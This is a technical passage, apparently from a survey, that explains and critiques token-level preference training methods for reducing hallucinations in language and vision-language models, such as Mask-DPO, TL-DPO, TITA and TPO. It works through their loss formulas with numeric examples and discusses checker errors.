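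This method is DPO with a token weight of either one or zero. False sentences in the chosen answer get zero, so training doesn't reinforce them. True sentences in the rejected answer also get zero, so training doesn't penalize them. The masked sentences stay in the text, so the model still uses them as context for the sentences that follow.

### The sofa pair with a mask

A sentence mask doesn't change the loss for the edited sofa pair. Each answer is a single sentence, true in the chosen answer and false in the rejected one, so the mask keeps both. The mask matters when answers mix true and false sentences. Suppose the chosen answer continues "A red lamp stands beside it", although there is no lamp, and the rejected answer continues "The sofa is grey", which is true. The log-ratios of these added sentences are again invented.

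| Sentence | Answer | Log-ratio | Share of DPO margin | Share of masked margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dogs and a cat (true) | Chosen | +1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Red lamp (false) | Chosen | +0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Three dogs and a cat (false) | Rejected | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Grey sofa (true) | Rejected | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.00 | 1.40 |

With $\beta=0.5$, plain DPO has a loss of 0.313 and Mask-DPO has a loss of 0.403. Plain DPO's loss is lower only because the model has become more likely to invent the lamp and less likely to give the sofa's true colour. Those two changes account for 30% of plain DPO's margin, and the mask excludes both.

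Gu, Zhang and colleagues expect phrase labels to work better than sentence labels, but they had no checker that could provide them. For edited pairs, finer labels could make the signal less focused. If a checker labelled each word of the original one-sentence pair, the loss would keep the whole chosen answer but only "three" from the rejected one. The margin would be $1.10+0.70=1.80$, and the number would account for 72% of it, compared with 93% under plain DPO. The words "On the sofa sit" would no longer cancel, because the mask would remove them only from the rejected answer. Reinforcing them does little harm, since they are true, but it spreads the credit over more words. A mask is more useful for answers written independently, which share little text that could cancel.

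### How Mask-DPO changed the model's answers

Gu, Zhang and colleagues trained on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics and tested on 177 questions about other topics. The share of true sentences, as measured by ANAH-v2, rose from 49.19% to 77.53%. Plain DPO reached 68.44%, and the much larger Llama3.1-70B-Instruct scored 53.44% without this training. The researchers didn't test the two parts of the mask separately, so it is unclear whether dropping false sentences or sparing true ones helped more.

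ANAH-v2 also supplied the training labels, so the model may have learned to score well on this particular checker. The researchers therefore also used FactScore, a checker that counts individual facts. FactScore results were much lower and improved less, from 19.43% to 25.56%, with plain DPO at 23.43%, but the ranking of the methods was the same. On a separate test of 183 biography requests, the FactScore result rose from 30.29% to 39.39%, close to the 70B model's 40.47%.

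The counts behind these percentages are less impressive, because the model became more accurate mainly by making fewer false statements rather than more correct ones. In the biographies, the average number of false facts fell by about half, from 31.57 to 15.24, but the number of correct facts also fell, from 16.83 to 12.16. On the main test, by FactScore's count, the number of correct facts barely changed (5.95 before training and 5.90 after), and the number of false ones fell somewhat.

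ANAH-v2, by contrast, found more true sentences after training. One possible reason is that it counts sentences without facts as true. Under the same rule, the loss reinforces these sentences in chosen answers and ignores them in rejected ones, so training on them directly can only make them more likely. One example in the paper fits this explanation. When asked about the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant, the trained model twice mentions the Māori people's "rich history" and claims that the pendant's exact purpose "is not well-documented", although the reference document describes it as a fertility symbol. One answer is weak evidence, but the explanation would be easy to test by leaving sentences without facts out of the loss in both chosen and rejected answers, much as FDPO did with its "analysis" segments.

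Accurate labels also didn't make every pair useful. When another model, InternLM2-7B, generated the answers, the final score was only 59.43%. In another version, Llama had the reference document when generating the chosen answers but not the rejected ones. This should have made the chosen answers better, but the trained model scored 39.43%, lower than before training. Gu, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the difference between the two prompts caused the drop.

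The effects on other skills were mixed. Scores fell from 52.72 to 47.68 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but rose from 26.77 to 31.82 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Scores on three other mathematics and coding tests changed by less than 2.5 points.

### What factuality training might change inside the model

The test topics never appeared in training, so some of what the model learned must have carried over from other topics. Gu, Zhang and colleagues propose that each model stores its knowledge as a kind of graph, with topics as nodes, and that it confuses facts more easily between topics that are closer together. Training the model to separate one topic from its neighbours would then improve its answers about the neighbours too.

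They got this idea by comparing training sets that each used a third of the data. The model scored 69.03% when trained on one question about every topic, but 65.04% when trained on three questions about each of a third of the topics. They then tested two predictions.

The first prediction was that training on topics near the test topics would help more than training on distant ones. They represented each topic by a vector from the model's last hidden layer, assigned every training topic to the closest test topic, and split the training topics into a near group and a far group. Llama scored 73.43% after training on the near group and 68.94% after training on the far group, a difference of 4.49 points. When they measured distance with vectors from other models, the difference was less than one point, about what they found between two random groups. InternLM2 showed the same pattern, with a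 difference of 2.43 points when using its own vectors.

This is decent evidence that the benefits of training spread along similarities specific to each model, though it comes from only two models. It doesn't establish that hallucinations come from mixing up neighbouring topics. A more direct test would check whether the false facts in an answer are true of a neighbouring topic.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues also predicted that training changes the model's knowledge rather than only making good answers more frequent. If it only changed the frequencies, the untrained model should catch up given enough attempts. They sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the best according to ANAH-v2. The untrained model's score rose from 47.79% with one attempt to 80.98% with 256, while the trained model's rose from 70.67% to 94.09%. Because a gap remained, they conclude that training had changed the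 model's knowledge.

That conclusion seems too strong. The gap narrowed from about 23 points to 13, and with 16 attempts the untrained model beat the trained model's single answer. However, scores near 100% leave little room for a gap, and the untrained model's best answers still had about three times the share of false sentences. The results could reflect a change in knowledge or a change in how readily the model produces short or cautious answers.

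### Severity weights and target words in vision-language models

Three methods use automatic labels to train vision-language models, where the checker has to compare the text with an image. All three correct the model's own answers to make preference pairs, but they differ in how they find the errors and how they use them in the loss. The last column gives the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's answers with a hallucinated object before and after training.

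| Method | Source of the labels | Text that gets the weight | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSA-DPO | A checker trained on GPT-4 and GPT-4V labels | The whole rejected answer, by severity | 46.3 → 5.3 |
| HD-DPO | GPT-4V, then the model in training | The whole rejected answer, by severity | 47.3 → 4.1 |
| TL-DPO | GPT-4o with reference answers | Only the corrected words | 66.8 → 20.1 |

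The different starting values for the same family of models suggest that the tests differed, so the results don't rank the methods.

HSA-DPO, by Xiao and colleagues, begins with labels for a small set of answers. GPT-4 labels image descriptions using a written list of the objects in the image and their positions, and GPT-4V labels answers to reasoning questions. Each false sentence gets a type, an explanation and a severity from 1 (a minor detail) to 3 (an error that changes the viewer's understanding of the scene). The method then trains an open model on these labels to find errors in new answers, and LLaVA-1.5 rewrites those answers. Xiao and colleagues report a cost of $600 for 16,000 preference pairs, compared with $4,800 for human annotation.

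The severity enters the loss through a single number, $S$, for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-S\,\rho(y_l)]\big)$$

Here $S$ is the average severity over all sentences in the rejected answer, with true sentences counting as zero.

HD-DPO uses the same form of loss but defines severity differently. Xu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), have GPT-4V find the false sentences and correct them with as few changes as possible. They then ask the model in training whether each false sentence contains a hallucination. The sentence scores 0.5 if the model recognises the error, 1 if it does so only after reading GPT-4V's explanation, and 1.5 if it still doesn't. They raise the score when a sentence has several types of error or an invented object. The weight for the pair is the average score of the false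 sentences, with longer sentences counting more. (HD-DPO also uses this weight to scale the model's representation of the image regions that the corrected sentences describe.)

Xiao and colleagues' severity scale reflects how badly an error would mislead a reader, while Xu and colleagues' mostly reflects how hard the error is for the model to detect. An invented pedestrian could therefore be serious on one scale and mild on the other.

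Both weights come from labels for individual sentences, but neither directs credit within an answer, because each multiplies the whole rejected answer, including its true sentences. The weight can also disturb the cancellation in edited pairs. If "three dogs" has a severity of 2, the words "On the sofa sit" count once in favour in the chosen answer and twice against in the rejected one, so training makes these true words less likely. The opposite happens when $S$ is below one. In HSA-DPO, a single error of severity 3, the worst level, in a six-sentence answer gives $S=0.5$, so the rejected answer gets only half the weight it would have in plain DPO.

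TL-DPO does assign credit within the answer. In *Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination*, Yoon, Song and Park (2025) restrict the text comparison to the words that changed. If a model reads a clock as 11:20 and the correct time is 15:26, only the two times enter the loss. In the sofa pair, the entire margin would come from "two" and "three".

The supplement to *Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination* describes how GPT-4o is used to find these words. The model first answers questions from Visual Genome, an image collection with labelled objects. GPT-4o then compares each response with the dataset's answer and, where the response is wrong, corrects it and marks the correction.

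A second loss pairs the corrected answer with two images, the original and a copy in which noise covers the relevant object. It trains the model to assign the answer a higher probability when the object is visible. This encourages the model to rely on the clock's face, for example, when it reads the time.

Yoon and colleagues argue that leaving out the other words loses nothing, because those words don't affect which answer people prefer. They assume that all of the reward lies in the corrected words, which is reasonable for a misread clock but less so when later sentences depend on the error. The method also worked less well on another model, Qwen-VL-Chat. The share of answers with a hallucinated object fell from 48.2% to 31.4%, but the score on LLaVA-Bench, the test of general helpfulness, also fell, from 67.6 to 64.0.

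### Reward models that judge each token

A checker can also act as a reward model, scoring text that a language model generates. Gunjal and colleagues built an early version by replacing InstructBLIP's output layer with a classifier. They trained the model to classify each sentence or smaller segment at its last token, leaving the earlier tokens unlabeled.

*TLDR* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) goes further and labels every token. Fu, Xiao and colleagues argue that a reward model that gives a whole text one label, however long the text is, may learn to rely too much on the wording and too little on the image. They create training data by altering text to produce "synthetic hard negatives", which are false examples designed to be hard to tell from true ones. For example, "two dogs" in a true caption could be changed to "three dogs". Deliberate errors are easy to produce and locate, but they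 may differ from the errors that a vision-language model makes by itself.

Fu and colleagues use TLDR's token labels to help models correct their own answers and to measure hallucination. They report that training with the labels also improves the underlying vision-language model, and that the labels make human annotation three times as fast. Automatic checking can therefore support human annotation, since a person can review a checker's labels more quickly than they can label from scratch.

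*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) introduces Perceval, which extracts the claims an answer makes about an image, compares them with the image and returns the false ones. Its developers use it in reinforcement learning for visual reasoning, where checking only the final answer doesn't locate the mistake. For text-only models, *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a detector designed to find hallucinations rather than to train models, though its developers think it could also supply token-level rewards.

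### Steering tokens without retraining the main model

Token-level Inference-Time Alignment (TITA) influences the main model's choice of words during generation without changing the model itself. In *Token-level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train a small vision-language model (1.5 billion parameters) on preference pairs and use its token probabilities as rewards.

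Making the pairs requires no annotators or fact checker. A model answers a question about the original image, and this becomes the rejected answer. It then answers the same question about several altered copies of the image, for example with a different contrast, and merges those responses into one chosen answer. The small model learns from whole answers with a loss like DPO's, without labels for individual tokens. It therefore has to learn which tokens are wrong by comparing many pairs, as in the Reddit demonstration with the altered salary.

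At each step of writing, the probability of the next token $y_t$ becomes

$$\pi(y_t)\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(y_t)\,\pi_r(y_t)^{\lambda}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the main model, $\pi_r$ the small one and $\lambda$ the strength of the guidance. (Chen and colleagues describe the reward as a log-ratio between the two models, but this rule uses the small model's probability directly.) Suppose the main model gives "three" a probability of 0.5 and "two" 0.3, while the small model gives them 0.2 and 0.6. With $\lambda=0.6$, the value they found to work best, "three" scores $0.5\times0.2^{0.6}\approx0.19$ and "two" scores $0.3\times0.6^{0.6}\approx0.22$. The combined system now favours the right number.

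For LLaVA-1.5-7B, TITA reduced the CHAIR rate of answers with a hallucinated object from 48.8% to 16.3%, and it added about 0.1 seconds to each query. For DeepSeek-VL2, which has 27 billion parameters, the rate fell from 41.3% to 12.5%. When Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-13B with ordinary DPO on the same pairs, the results were almost identical to TITA's (92.9 and 92.6 on POPE, for example), but DPO took 11 hours to train and TITA took 0.6. TITA's advantage over DPO is therefore its shorter training time, at least for the models they compared.

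### When the checker is wrong

With these methods, labeling mistakes come from the checker instead of the annotator. Xu and colleagues checked the results by hand and found that GPT-4V detected and corrected errors with 93.5% accuracy. Xiao and colleagues tested their checker on text segments with human labels. It caught 88.8% of the false segments, and 87.8% of the segments it flagged were false. GPT-4V, given two examples, caught 98.7% of the false segments, but only 59.7% of the segments it flagged were false.

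Those results depend on how much of the text is false, so a checker that works well on a model that hallucinates often can become unreliable as the model improves. The figures for Xiao and colleagues' checker imply that slightly more than half of the test segments were false and that it wrongly flagged about 14% of the true ones. Suppose a better model writes 100 segments, of which only 10 are false. At the same error rates, the checker would flag about 9 of the false segments and 13 of the true ones, so most of its flags would be wrong.

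The damage from a wrong label depends on the training method. In Mask-DPO, a missed error in the chosen answer and a true sentence wrongly flagged in the rejected answer both stay in the loss, as they would in plain DPO. Flagging a true sentence in the chosen answer, or missing an error in the rejected one, removes a useful sentence from training. No wrong label turns a reward into a penalty, because the mask only keeps or drops sentences.

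Methods that rewrite the answer carry a greater risk. After a false alarm, the rewriter may replace a correct "two dogs" with "three dogs", and training will then favour the wrong number. Mask-DPO is also more exposed to checker errors when it selects its pairs. The answer that ANAH-v2 ranks best of 32 ranks there partly because ANAH-v2 missed errors in it, so missed errors will tend to collect in the chosen answers. Random mistakes may average out over thousands of pairs, but training will reinforce any kind of error that the checker consistently misses.

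Several experiments suggest that the checker's quality matters a great deal. When Xiao and colleagues had LLaVA rewrite answers without the checker's labels, 42.1% of the trained model's answers still contained a hallucinated object, compared with 5.3% for the full method. LLaVA evidently couldn't find the errors without help. In the Mask-DPO experiments, plain DPO scored 68.44% with pairs chosen by ANAH-v2, while FactTune, an earlier method that uses plain DPO with pairs chosen by FactScore, scored 56.83%. The model trained on ANAH-v2's pairs scored slightly higher even when graded by FactScore.

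Poor token labels may be worse than none. Gu, Zhang and colleagues also tried SePO, which uses a separate model to estimate a reward for each token. It scored 58.45%, ten points below plain DPO. They suspect that the separate model's estimates were poor because it wasn't trained for this task.

### True sentences that depend on false ones

Labelling sentences one at a time causes problems when they depend on each other. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and a cat, and the chosen answer reads "On the sofa sit three dogs. There are three animals in all." The second sentence is true only because the model miscounted the dogs and left out the cat. Mask-DPO would drop the first sentence from the loss and keep the second. But the second sentence's probability still depends on the first, so training would make the model more likely to write "three animals" after "three dogs", which wouldn't necessarily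 help it recognise the cat.

Labels can also be ambiguous. In "A red lamp stands beside the sofa. It is next to the window", the second sentence may be true if "it" means the sofa, but it is false if "it" means the lamp, which the model invented. Mask-DPO's formula gives the checker each sentence with the question but not the preceding sentences. A checker working that way can't tell what "it" refers to.

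False sentences can also depend on earlier ones. If a rejected answer continues "The third dog is asleep", Mask-DPO penalises that sentence as well as the original miscount. But once the model has written "three dogs", describing the third one is a natural continuation. Most of the blame belongs to the miscount, which made the later error likely, and the mask cannot shift blame back to it.

TL-DPO avoids some of this by cutting off the text labels after the corrected words, so the model doesn't train on whatever followed the mistake. However, this also means the model learns nothing from the rest of the answer. SENTINEL, the sentence-level method in Guo and colleagues' survey, aims to correct a hallucination earlier, before others follow from it. It compares the outputs of several object detectors to build preference pairs for single sentences, and its loss takes the preceding context into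 account.

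## Rewarding tokens that depend on the image: visual-anchored rewards

The checkers described above all rely on something outside the model being trained, such as a reference document or GPT-4V. Token Preference Optimization (TPO), published by Gu and colleagues in the Findings of EMNLP 2025, needs no outside source. It damages the image, measures how far each word's score falls, and treats a large fall as a sign that the word depends on the image.

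### Why the image might show which words matter

In arguing for TPO, Gu and colleagues expect vision-language models to favour likely wording even when the image contradicts it, because the models learn from huge amounts of text. They infer that hallucinations fall mainly on "visual-anchored tokens", the words most closely tied to the image, and that training should emphasise these words more. Finding them shouldn't require annotators, because the model's scores for them should fall when the image is made harder to see.

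The first step has some support from the older captioning systems, which mentioned forks that weren't in the image because the word "fork" often follows "broccoli" and "plate". The second step is plausible, but the paper doesn't count errors by type of word. A false statement about an image must contain at least one word about the image, so errors will fall on such words. Most of those words may still be correct, since a typical description in the RLHF-V data had only a few errors.

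The third step partly conflicts with the first. If a model generates "fork" from learned associations rather than from the image, blurring the image may hardly change the score for "fork". The test would then miss the kind of mistake that motivates the method. This problem underlies a later criticism of TPO, that it reinforces visual information the model already uses.

### From a noisy image to a token reward

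TPO begins with an ordinary preference pair and the image $v$. It makes a damaged copy $v_c$ by adding random noise $\epsilon$ in $k$ steps, as in the image generators known as diffusion models:

$$v_c=\sqrt{\bar\xi_k}\;v+\sqrt{1-\bar\xi_k}\;\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\xi_k$ falls from nearly one towards zero as $k$ grows, so the picture fades while the noise gets stronger. Gu and colleagues use 500 of a possible 1,000 steps. Their appendix gives a formula for the step sizes, but multiplying these together as printed would remove more than 99% of the picture immediately. Diffusion models normally multiply together one minus each step size, and the code presumably does the same. If so, 500 steps leave the picture at about 86% of its original strength and add noise at about half strength. The model can still recognize the scene but loses much of the detail.

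The model then reads the same answer twice, once with each image. For each token, TPO takes the logit, which is the raw score that the model gives a token before converting all the scores into probabilities. The visual sensitivity $s_t$ is the fall in that score:

$$s_t=\text{logit}(y_t\mid x,v,y_{<t})-\text{logit}(y_t\mid x,v_c,y_{<t})$$

A word should have an $s_t$ near zero if the rest of the sentence makes it obvious, and a larger one if the model needs the image to choose it. If the noise makes a word more likely, its $s_t$ is negative.

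The next step turns $s_t$ into the visual-anchored reward $c_t$:

$$c_t=\begin{cases}0.5+\sigma(s_t)&\text{if the token is in the chosen answer}\\1.5-\sigma(s_t)&\text{if it is in the rejected answer.}\end{cases}$$

When $s_t$ is 0, $c_t$ is 1 in both answers. When $s_t$ is 2, $c_t$ is 1.38 in the chosen answer and 0.62 in the rejected one. $c_t$ always lies between 0.5 and 1.5.

TPO calculates $c_t$ with the model in training and again with the frozen reference model. The log of their ratio joins the token's usual log-ratio $\ell_t$ in the DPO loss:

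$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\Big[\sum_t(\ell_t^{\,w}+h_t^{\,w})-\sum_t(\ell_t^{\,l}+h_t^{\,l})\Big]\right),\qquad h_t=\log\frac{c_t^{\theta}}{c_t^{\text{ref}}}$$

Gu and colleagues call the method self-calibrated because $c_t^\theta$ changes with the model at every training step. The added term $h_t$ stays between $-\log 3$ and $\log 3$ (about $\pm1.10$), so it can't make any single token dominate the comparison.

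The signs make sense if the aim is to raise visual sensitivity everywhere, because a higher $s_t$ increases the margin in both answers. In the chosen answer, it does so by raising $c_t$. In the rejected answer, it lowers $c_t$, but the loss subtracts that answer's total.

### Misprints in the loss

The paper's printed formulas are not all consistent with this. Its starting formula correctly subtracts the rejected answer's total from the chosen answer's, but the token-by-token version of the same loss has a plus sign between the two totals. Taken literally, that version would reward the model for making the rejected answer more likely.

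The paper also splits the loss into the ordinary DPO loss plus a separate visual part, $\log\sigma(\beta\,[\sum_t h_t^{\,w}-\sum_t h_t^{\,l}])$. This split is invalid because $\log\sigma$ of a sum isn't the sum of the $\log\sigma$ of each term. For the edited sofa pair with $\beta=0.5$, the ordinary margin was 0.70 and the DPO loss was 0.403. Suppose the visual terms add 0.20 to the margin. The full loss is then $-\log\sigma(0.90)\approx0.341$, but the split version gives $0.403-0.598=-0.195$, which is impossible because a loss of this form can't be negative. The visual part also has the wrong sign. If the visual terms add 0.40 instead of 0.20, the full loss falls to 0.287, as intended, but the split version rises to $-0.110$.

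These are probably errors in the write-up only. TPO beat plain DPO on most of the hallucination tests using the same pairs, which would be unlikely if it had been trained to prefer rejected answers.

A more fundamental problem is that DPO's proof doesn't apply to TPO, so the loss has to be judged by what it does in training. DPO's closed form describes a probability distribution over answers, but TPO multiplies each answer's probability by the product of its $c_t$ values, and the results no longer add up to one. The value of $c_t$ also depends on whether the answer was labeled chosen or rejected, so an answer outside the dataset has no defined reward.

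### Adding a reward instead of multiplying by a weight

TPO multiplies each token's probability by its reward, as Gu and colleagues describe, but it does so inside a logarithm, where multiplication becomes addition. A token weight in the usual sense would multiply $\ell_t$ itself, as $\gamma$ does in RLHF-V, and a chosen token with $s_t=2$ would count 1.38 times from the first step. In TPO, the added term $h_t$ starts at zero for every token because the trained model and the reference model start out identical. The reward therefore affects the loss only when a token's visual sensitivity changes.

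The effect on the model depends on whether the implementation lets gradients flow through $c_t$ during training. If it does, the model learns to change its visual sensitivity. If it instead treats $c_t$ as a fixed number, TPO would assign no credit to particular tokens, because the visual terms would only change the size of the whole pair's update. For the sofa pair with an extra 0.20 in the margin, the coefficient on every token, including both "two" and "the", would drop from 0.166 to 0.145.

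Gu and colleagues write that the added term will encourage visual sensitivity to rise, which only makes sense if gradients flow through $c_t$. According to the README for the public code, GitLink's *TPO*, the loss is in tpo_trainer.py, with one function for chosen answers and another for rejected ones. This matches the two-sided rule for $c_t$, but the README doesn't cover whether those functions block gradients. In the training curves, rewards in the chosen answers approached their maximum and those in the rejected answers approached their minimum, which means that visual sensitivity rose in both. There is no obvious reason for plain DPO to raise visual sensitivity in a rejected answer, so gradients probably do flow through $c_t$.

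If they do, the formula has a surprising consequence. The numbers in this table are calculated from the formula and don't appear in the paper. Two tokens each gain 2 points of visual sensitivity during training, but one starts high and the other starts low. The last two columns give the resulting increase in the margin, before multiplying by $\beta$.

| Token | $s_t$ in reference model | $s_t$ in trained model | Gain if chosen | Gain if rejected |
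|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the image | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Hardly depends on it | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

For the first token in a chosen answer, $c_t$ rises from 1.381 to 1.482, and the log of the ratio is 0.07. For the second, it rises from 1.050 to 1.400, and the log of the ratio is 0.29. The reward for the same improvement is about four times as large on the second token, which hardly depended on the image.

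The sigmoid $\sigma$ is steep near zero and flattens out on both sides, so at the start of training, the push towards higher visual sensitivity in a chosen answer is about three times as strong at $s_t=0.2$ as at $s_t=2$. The push is strongest at about $s_t=-0.5$ in chosen answers and $s_t=+0.5$ in rejected ones. The added term therefore pushes hardest on tokens with little connection to the image. This is close to the opposite of the usual description of TPO, which says it concentrates on visual-anchored tokens. It also complicates the criticism that the method reinforces the model's existing use of the image.

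TPO's training pairs make this stronger. They are RLHF-V's edited pairs, in which a shared opening such as "On the sofa sit" cancels exactly under plain DPO. The visual terms don't cancel, because $c_t$ follows opposite rules in the two answers and both gains have the same sign. If "sofa" has the values of the first token in the table, its gains add up to $0.07+0.18=0.25$. If "the" has those of the second, its gains add up to 0.75. TPO therefore trains the model to make these words depend more on the image, even though the annotator's edit had removed them from the comparison.

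False words in rejected answers raise a different problem. For the photograph of two dogs, DPO should make "three" less likely, but the visual term rewards a higher score for "three" with the clear image than with the noisy one. Suppose the model gives "three" a probability of 0.5 and the word's visual sensitivity is zero. In the gradient of the margin, the DPO part pushes down the score for "three" under the clear image with a strength of 0.5, and the visual part pushes it up with a strength of 0.25, which cancels half of the correction. (The visual part also pushes down the score under the noisy image, which may help indirectly because both scores depend on the same parameters.) The clear image should make a false word less likely than the noisy image does, so the word's visual sensitivity should be negative.

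Gu and colleagues intend to raise visual sensitivity in all answers, including rejected ones. This is easier to justify for the true words in a rejected answer than for the false ones, and in RLHF-V pairs the large majority of the words are true. Exempting the words that the annotator changed would be simple.

### How visual sensitivity changed in training

Using LLaVA-1.5-7B, Gu and colleagues tested whether visual sensitivity identifies the words that depend on the image by averaging it over two groups of tokens in MMHal-Bench. They expected nouns and adjectives, which made up 39.6% of the tokens in the human-written reference answers, to be the most closely tied to the image.

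| Text | Model | Nouns and adjectives | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | Before TPO | 1.83 | 0.90 |
| Reference answers | After TPO | 5.72 | 4.87 |
| The model's own answers | Before TPO | 1.48 | 0.83 |
| The model's own answers | After TPO | 5.67 | 4.59 |

Before training, nouns and adjectives scored about twice as high on visual sensitivity as other words. This is reasonable evidence that the score is related to the image, though the grouping is crude. It counts "three" and "beside" as other words, even though numbers and positions together made up over a third of the errors in the RLHF-V corrections.

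In the first column, nouns and adjectives also scored lower in the model's own answers than in the reference answers. This would fit the idea that the model produced some of them from learned word patterns rather than from the image. However, the two sets of answers differ in other ways, and the paper doesn't compare true words with false ones, which would test the idea much more directly.

After training, every average was far higher. In the reference answers, which stayed the same, nouns and adjectives gained 3.89 points and other words gained 3.97, so the ratio between the groups fell from 2.0 to 1.2. Gu and colleagues conclude that TPO ties the generated tokens more closely to the image, and the increase supports this. It doesn't support the claim that TPO singles out visual words, since "the" and "beside" seem to have gained about as much as "lamp". In the model's own answers, the gap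 between the groups widened from 0.65 to 1.08 points, but the ratio still fell, and the trained model had also written different answers.

After training, the rewards for nouns and adjectives were almost the same as those for other words. Putting the average scores for the reference answers into the formula for chosen tokens gives rewards of 1.36 for nouns and adjectives and 1.21 for other words before training, and 1.497 and 1.492 after it.

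The same averages allow a rough estimate of where the push goes at the start. It is about twice as strong at 0.90 as at 1.83, and other words are more numerous, so they would receive about three-quarters of the total. (This is again a calculation from the formula. It treats each group as if all its tokens had the average score, and it uses test answers in place of the training data.)

Visual sensitivity can increase without the model making more use of the image. Probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged. Suppose "two" and "three" have logits of 4 and 3 with the clear image, and 3 each with the noisy one. Their visual sensitivities are 1 and 0. If training adds 2 to every logit whenever the image is clear, the sensitivities become 3 and 2. The loss would reward this change even though the model is exactly as likely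 to write "three" as before.

Such a shift could explain why all types of words gained about four points, but the paper reports nothing to confirm this. Measuring the fall in each token's log-probability would exclude the effect of a common shift, because the shift doesn't change that fall. Scoring a model trained with plain DPO would also help, since the paper gives averages only before and after TPO.

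This objection applies less to the total attention from the answer to the image, which measures how much the model draws on the image's vectors while writing. It rose from 0.14 to 0.17 on MMHal-Bench after TPO training. TPO doesn't train on attention directly, so the rise is some evidence of a real change in how the model works. But attention to the image doesn't guarantee a correct reading of it. In one of the paper's examples, the model's attention to the image before TPO training was high when it hallucinated the word "USB".

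### How much noise TPO needs

Gu and colleagues trained further versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with different amounts of noise, and one with a blank white image in place of the noisy copy. Higher scores are better on AMBER's yes/no questions and on HallusionBench. The MMHal-Bench figures are the percentage of answers with a hallucination, so lower is better.

| Damaged image | AMBER F1 | MMHal-Bench | HallusionBench accuracy |
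|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 74.3 | 61.5 | 47.2 |
| 0 steps | 82.6 | 58.3 | 49.4 |
| 250 steps | 84.5 | 53.1 | 49.5 |
| 500 steps | 85.0 | 51.0 | 50.2 |
| 750 steps | 85.0 | 52.1 | 50.0 |
| 999 steps | 85.0 | 52.1 | 49.7 |
| White image | 82.7 | 55.2 | 49.3 |

The stated reason for choosing 500 steps is that, with this much noise, the model can still make out the outline of the scene but misses the details, so it is prone to hallucinate the visual words. The results are compatible with this, but they hardly distinguish 500 steps from 750 or 999. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, so the difference between 51.0% and 52.1% is a single answer. The safer conclusion is that TPO needs a fair amount of noise and that the exact amount matters little above 500 steps.

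Noise also changed which HallusionBench questions the model got right. As noise increased from 0 to 500 steps, accuracy on edited images rose from 45.4% to 48.4%, while accuracy on the original images fell from 44.4% to 41.8%, slightly below the untrained model's 42.6%. Answering from memory leads to errors on the edited images, so this pattern is consistent with stronger noise training the model to rely on the image instead, which slightly lowers accuracy where memory was right.

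The results of the version with zero steps are harder to explain. If the two images were identical, every $s_t$ would be zero in both models, so every $h_t$ would also be zero and TPO would be plain DPO. The zero-step version does have the same hallucination rate as plain DPO on MMHal-Bench. But on HallusionBench, it achieves 5.6 of the 6.4 points of accuracy that the full method gains over DPO.

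Gu and colleagues attribute the effect to their code, which converts each image to a grid of numbers, adds the noise and converts the result back to an image. They report that these conversions lose some information. Their formula also adds a small amount of noise even at step zero. If the reading of the step sizes above is right, that noise is about one brightness level out of 256. Such faint differences seem unlikely to teach a model to see better. Chance variation between training runs may explain part of the effect, since they trained every version with the same random seed. Repeating plain DPO and the zero-step version with several seeds would show how much of the gap persists across seeds.

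The white image is puzzling in the other direction. It removes the whole picture, so it should act like very heavy noise, yet its AMBER score is close to that of zero steps. Gu and colleagues suggest that noisy images are better at provoking hallucinations. The shape of $\sigma$ may also explain the result. If a blank image greatly lowered the scores of visual words, $\sigma$ would already be nearly flat for them, and they would get almost no push. Gu and colleagues don't report the average visual sensitivity with a white image, which would help to decide between the two explanations.

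They also varied the constant in $c_t$, which is 0.5 in the standard version. Only the ratio of the two rewards enters the loss, so a token whose sensitivity stays at zero adds nothing to the loss whatever the constant is. This contradicts their reason for choosing 0.5, which was that a token with no visual sensitivity would then have a reward of one and add nothing. The constant does change the strength of the push. With 0, the push is stronger, and it favours low-sensitivity words even more in chosen answers but high-sensitivity words in rejected ones. This version did worst on all three tests, with an MMHal-Bench rate of 56.3%. With 1, the push is weaker, and the rate was 49.0%, two answers better than with 0.5. Results on AMBER and HallusionBench were slightly better with 0.5.

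### The price of a second look

TPO takes longer to train than DPO because it also runs the model on noisy images. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on eight A100 GPUs took 84 minutes with DPO and 117 with TPO, about 40% longer. Making the noisy images takes almost no time, because TPO does it once while preparing the data. The trained model doesn't need a second image, so it answers users as quickly as before.

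Methods that change how a model picks its words as it answers need no extra training. Gu and colleagues compared TPO with two of them, VCD and OPERA. Both had hallucinations in 54.2% of MMHal-Bench answers, only three answers more than TPO, but their AMBER scores were much lower, at 74.9 and 78.3. Since these methods work on a model that is already trained, Gu and colleagues expect that combining them with preference training would work better than either alone.

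TPO's main selling point is that an extra half hour of computing costs much less than paying people to mark false segments. The saving is smaller than it seems with RLHF-V's pairs, though, because comparing the two texts already shows which words the annotators changed. A signal that needs no annotation would be more valuable for pairs whose answers were written independently, since comparing those texts reveals little, but Gu and colleagues didn't train on any such pairs.

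They suggest making the signal more precise by adding noise only to particular objects in the image. If noise over the dogs lowered the score for "two" but didn't change the score for "sofa", visual sensitivity would show which part of the image a word depends on. This would require a person or a tool to find the relevant object in each image, as TL-DPO does when it covers the clock face, so TPO would no longer be free of outside labels.

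## Comparing predictions with and without the image: visual guidance and image-text similarity

Gu and colleagues find image-dependent words by adding noise to the image. Vision-guided DPO (V-DPO) instead removes the image and compares the model's predictions with and without it, while Cat-PO keeps the image and measures how closely each word matches the model's own image features. V-DPO makes its comparison word by word but uses the result to set the strength of the update for a whole preference pair, whereas Cat-PO gives different tokens different weights.

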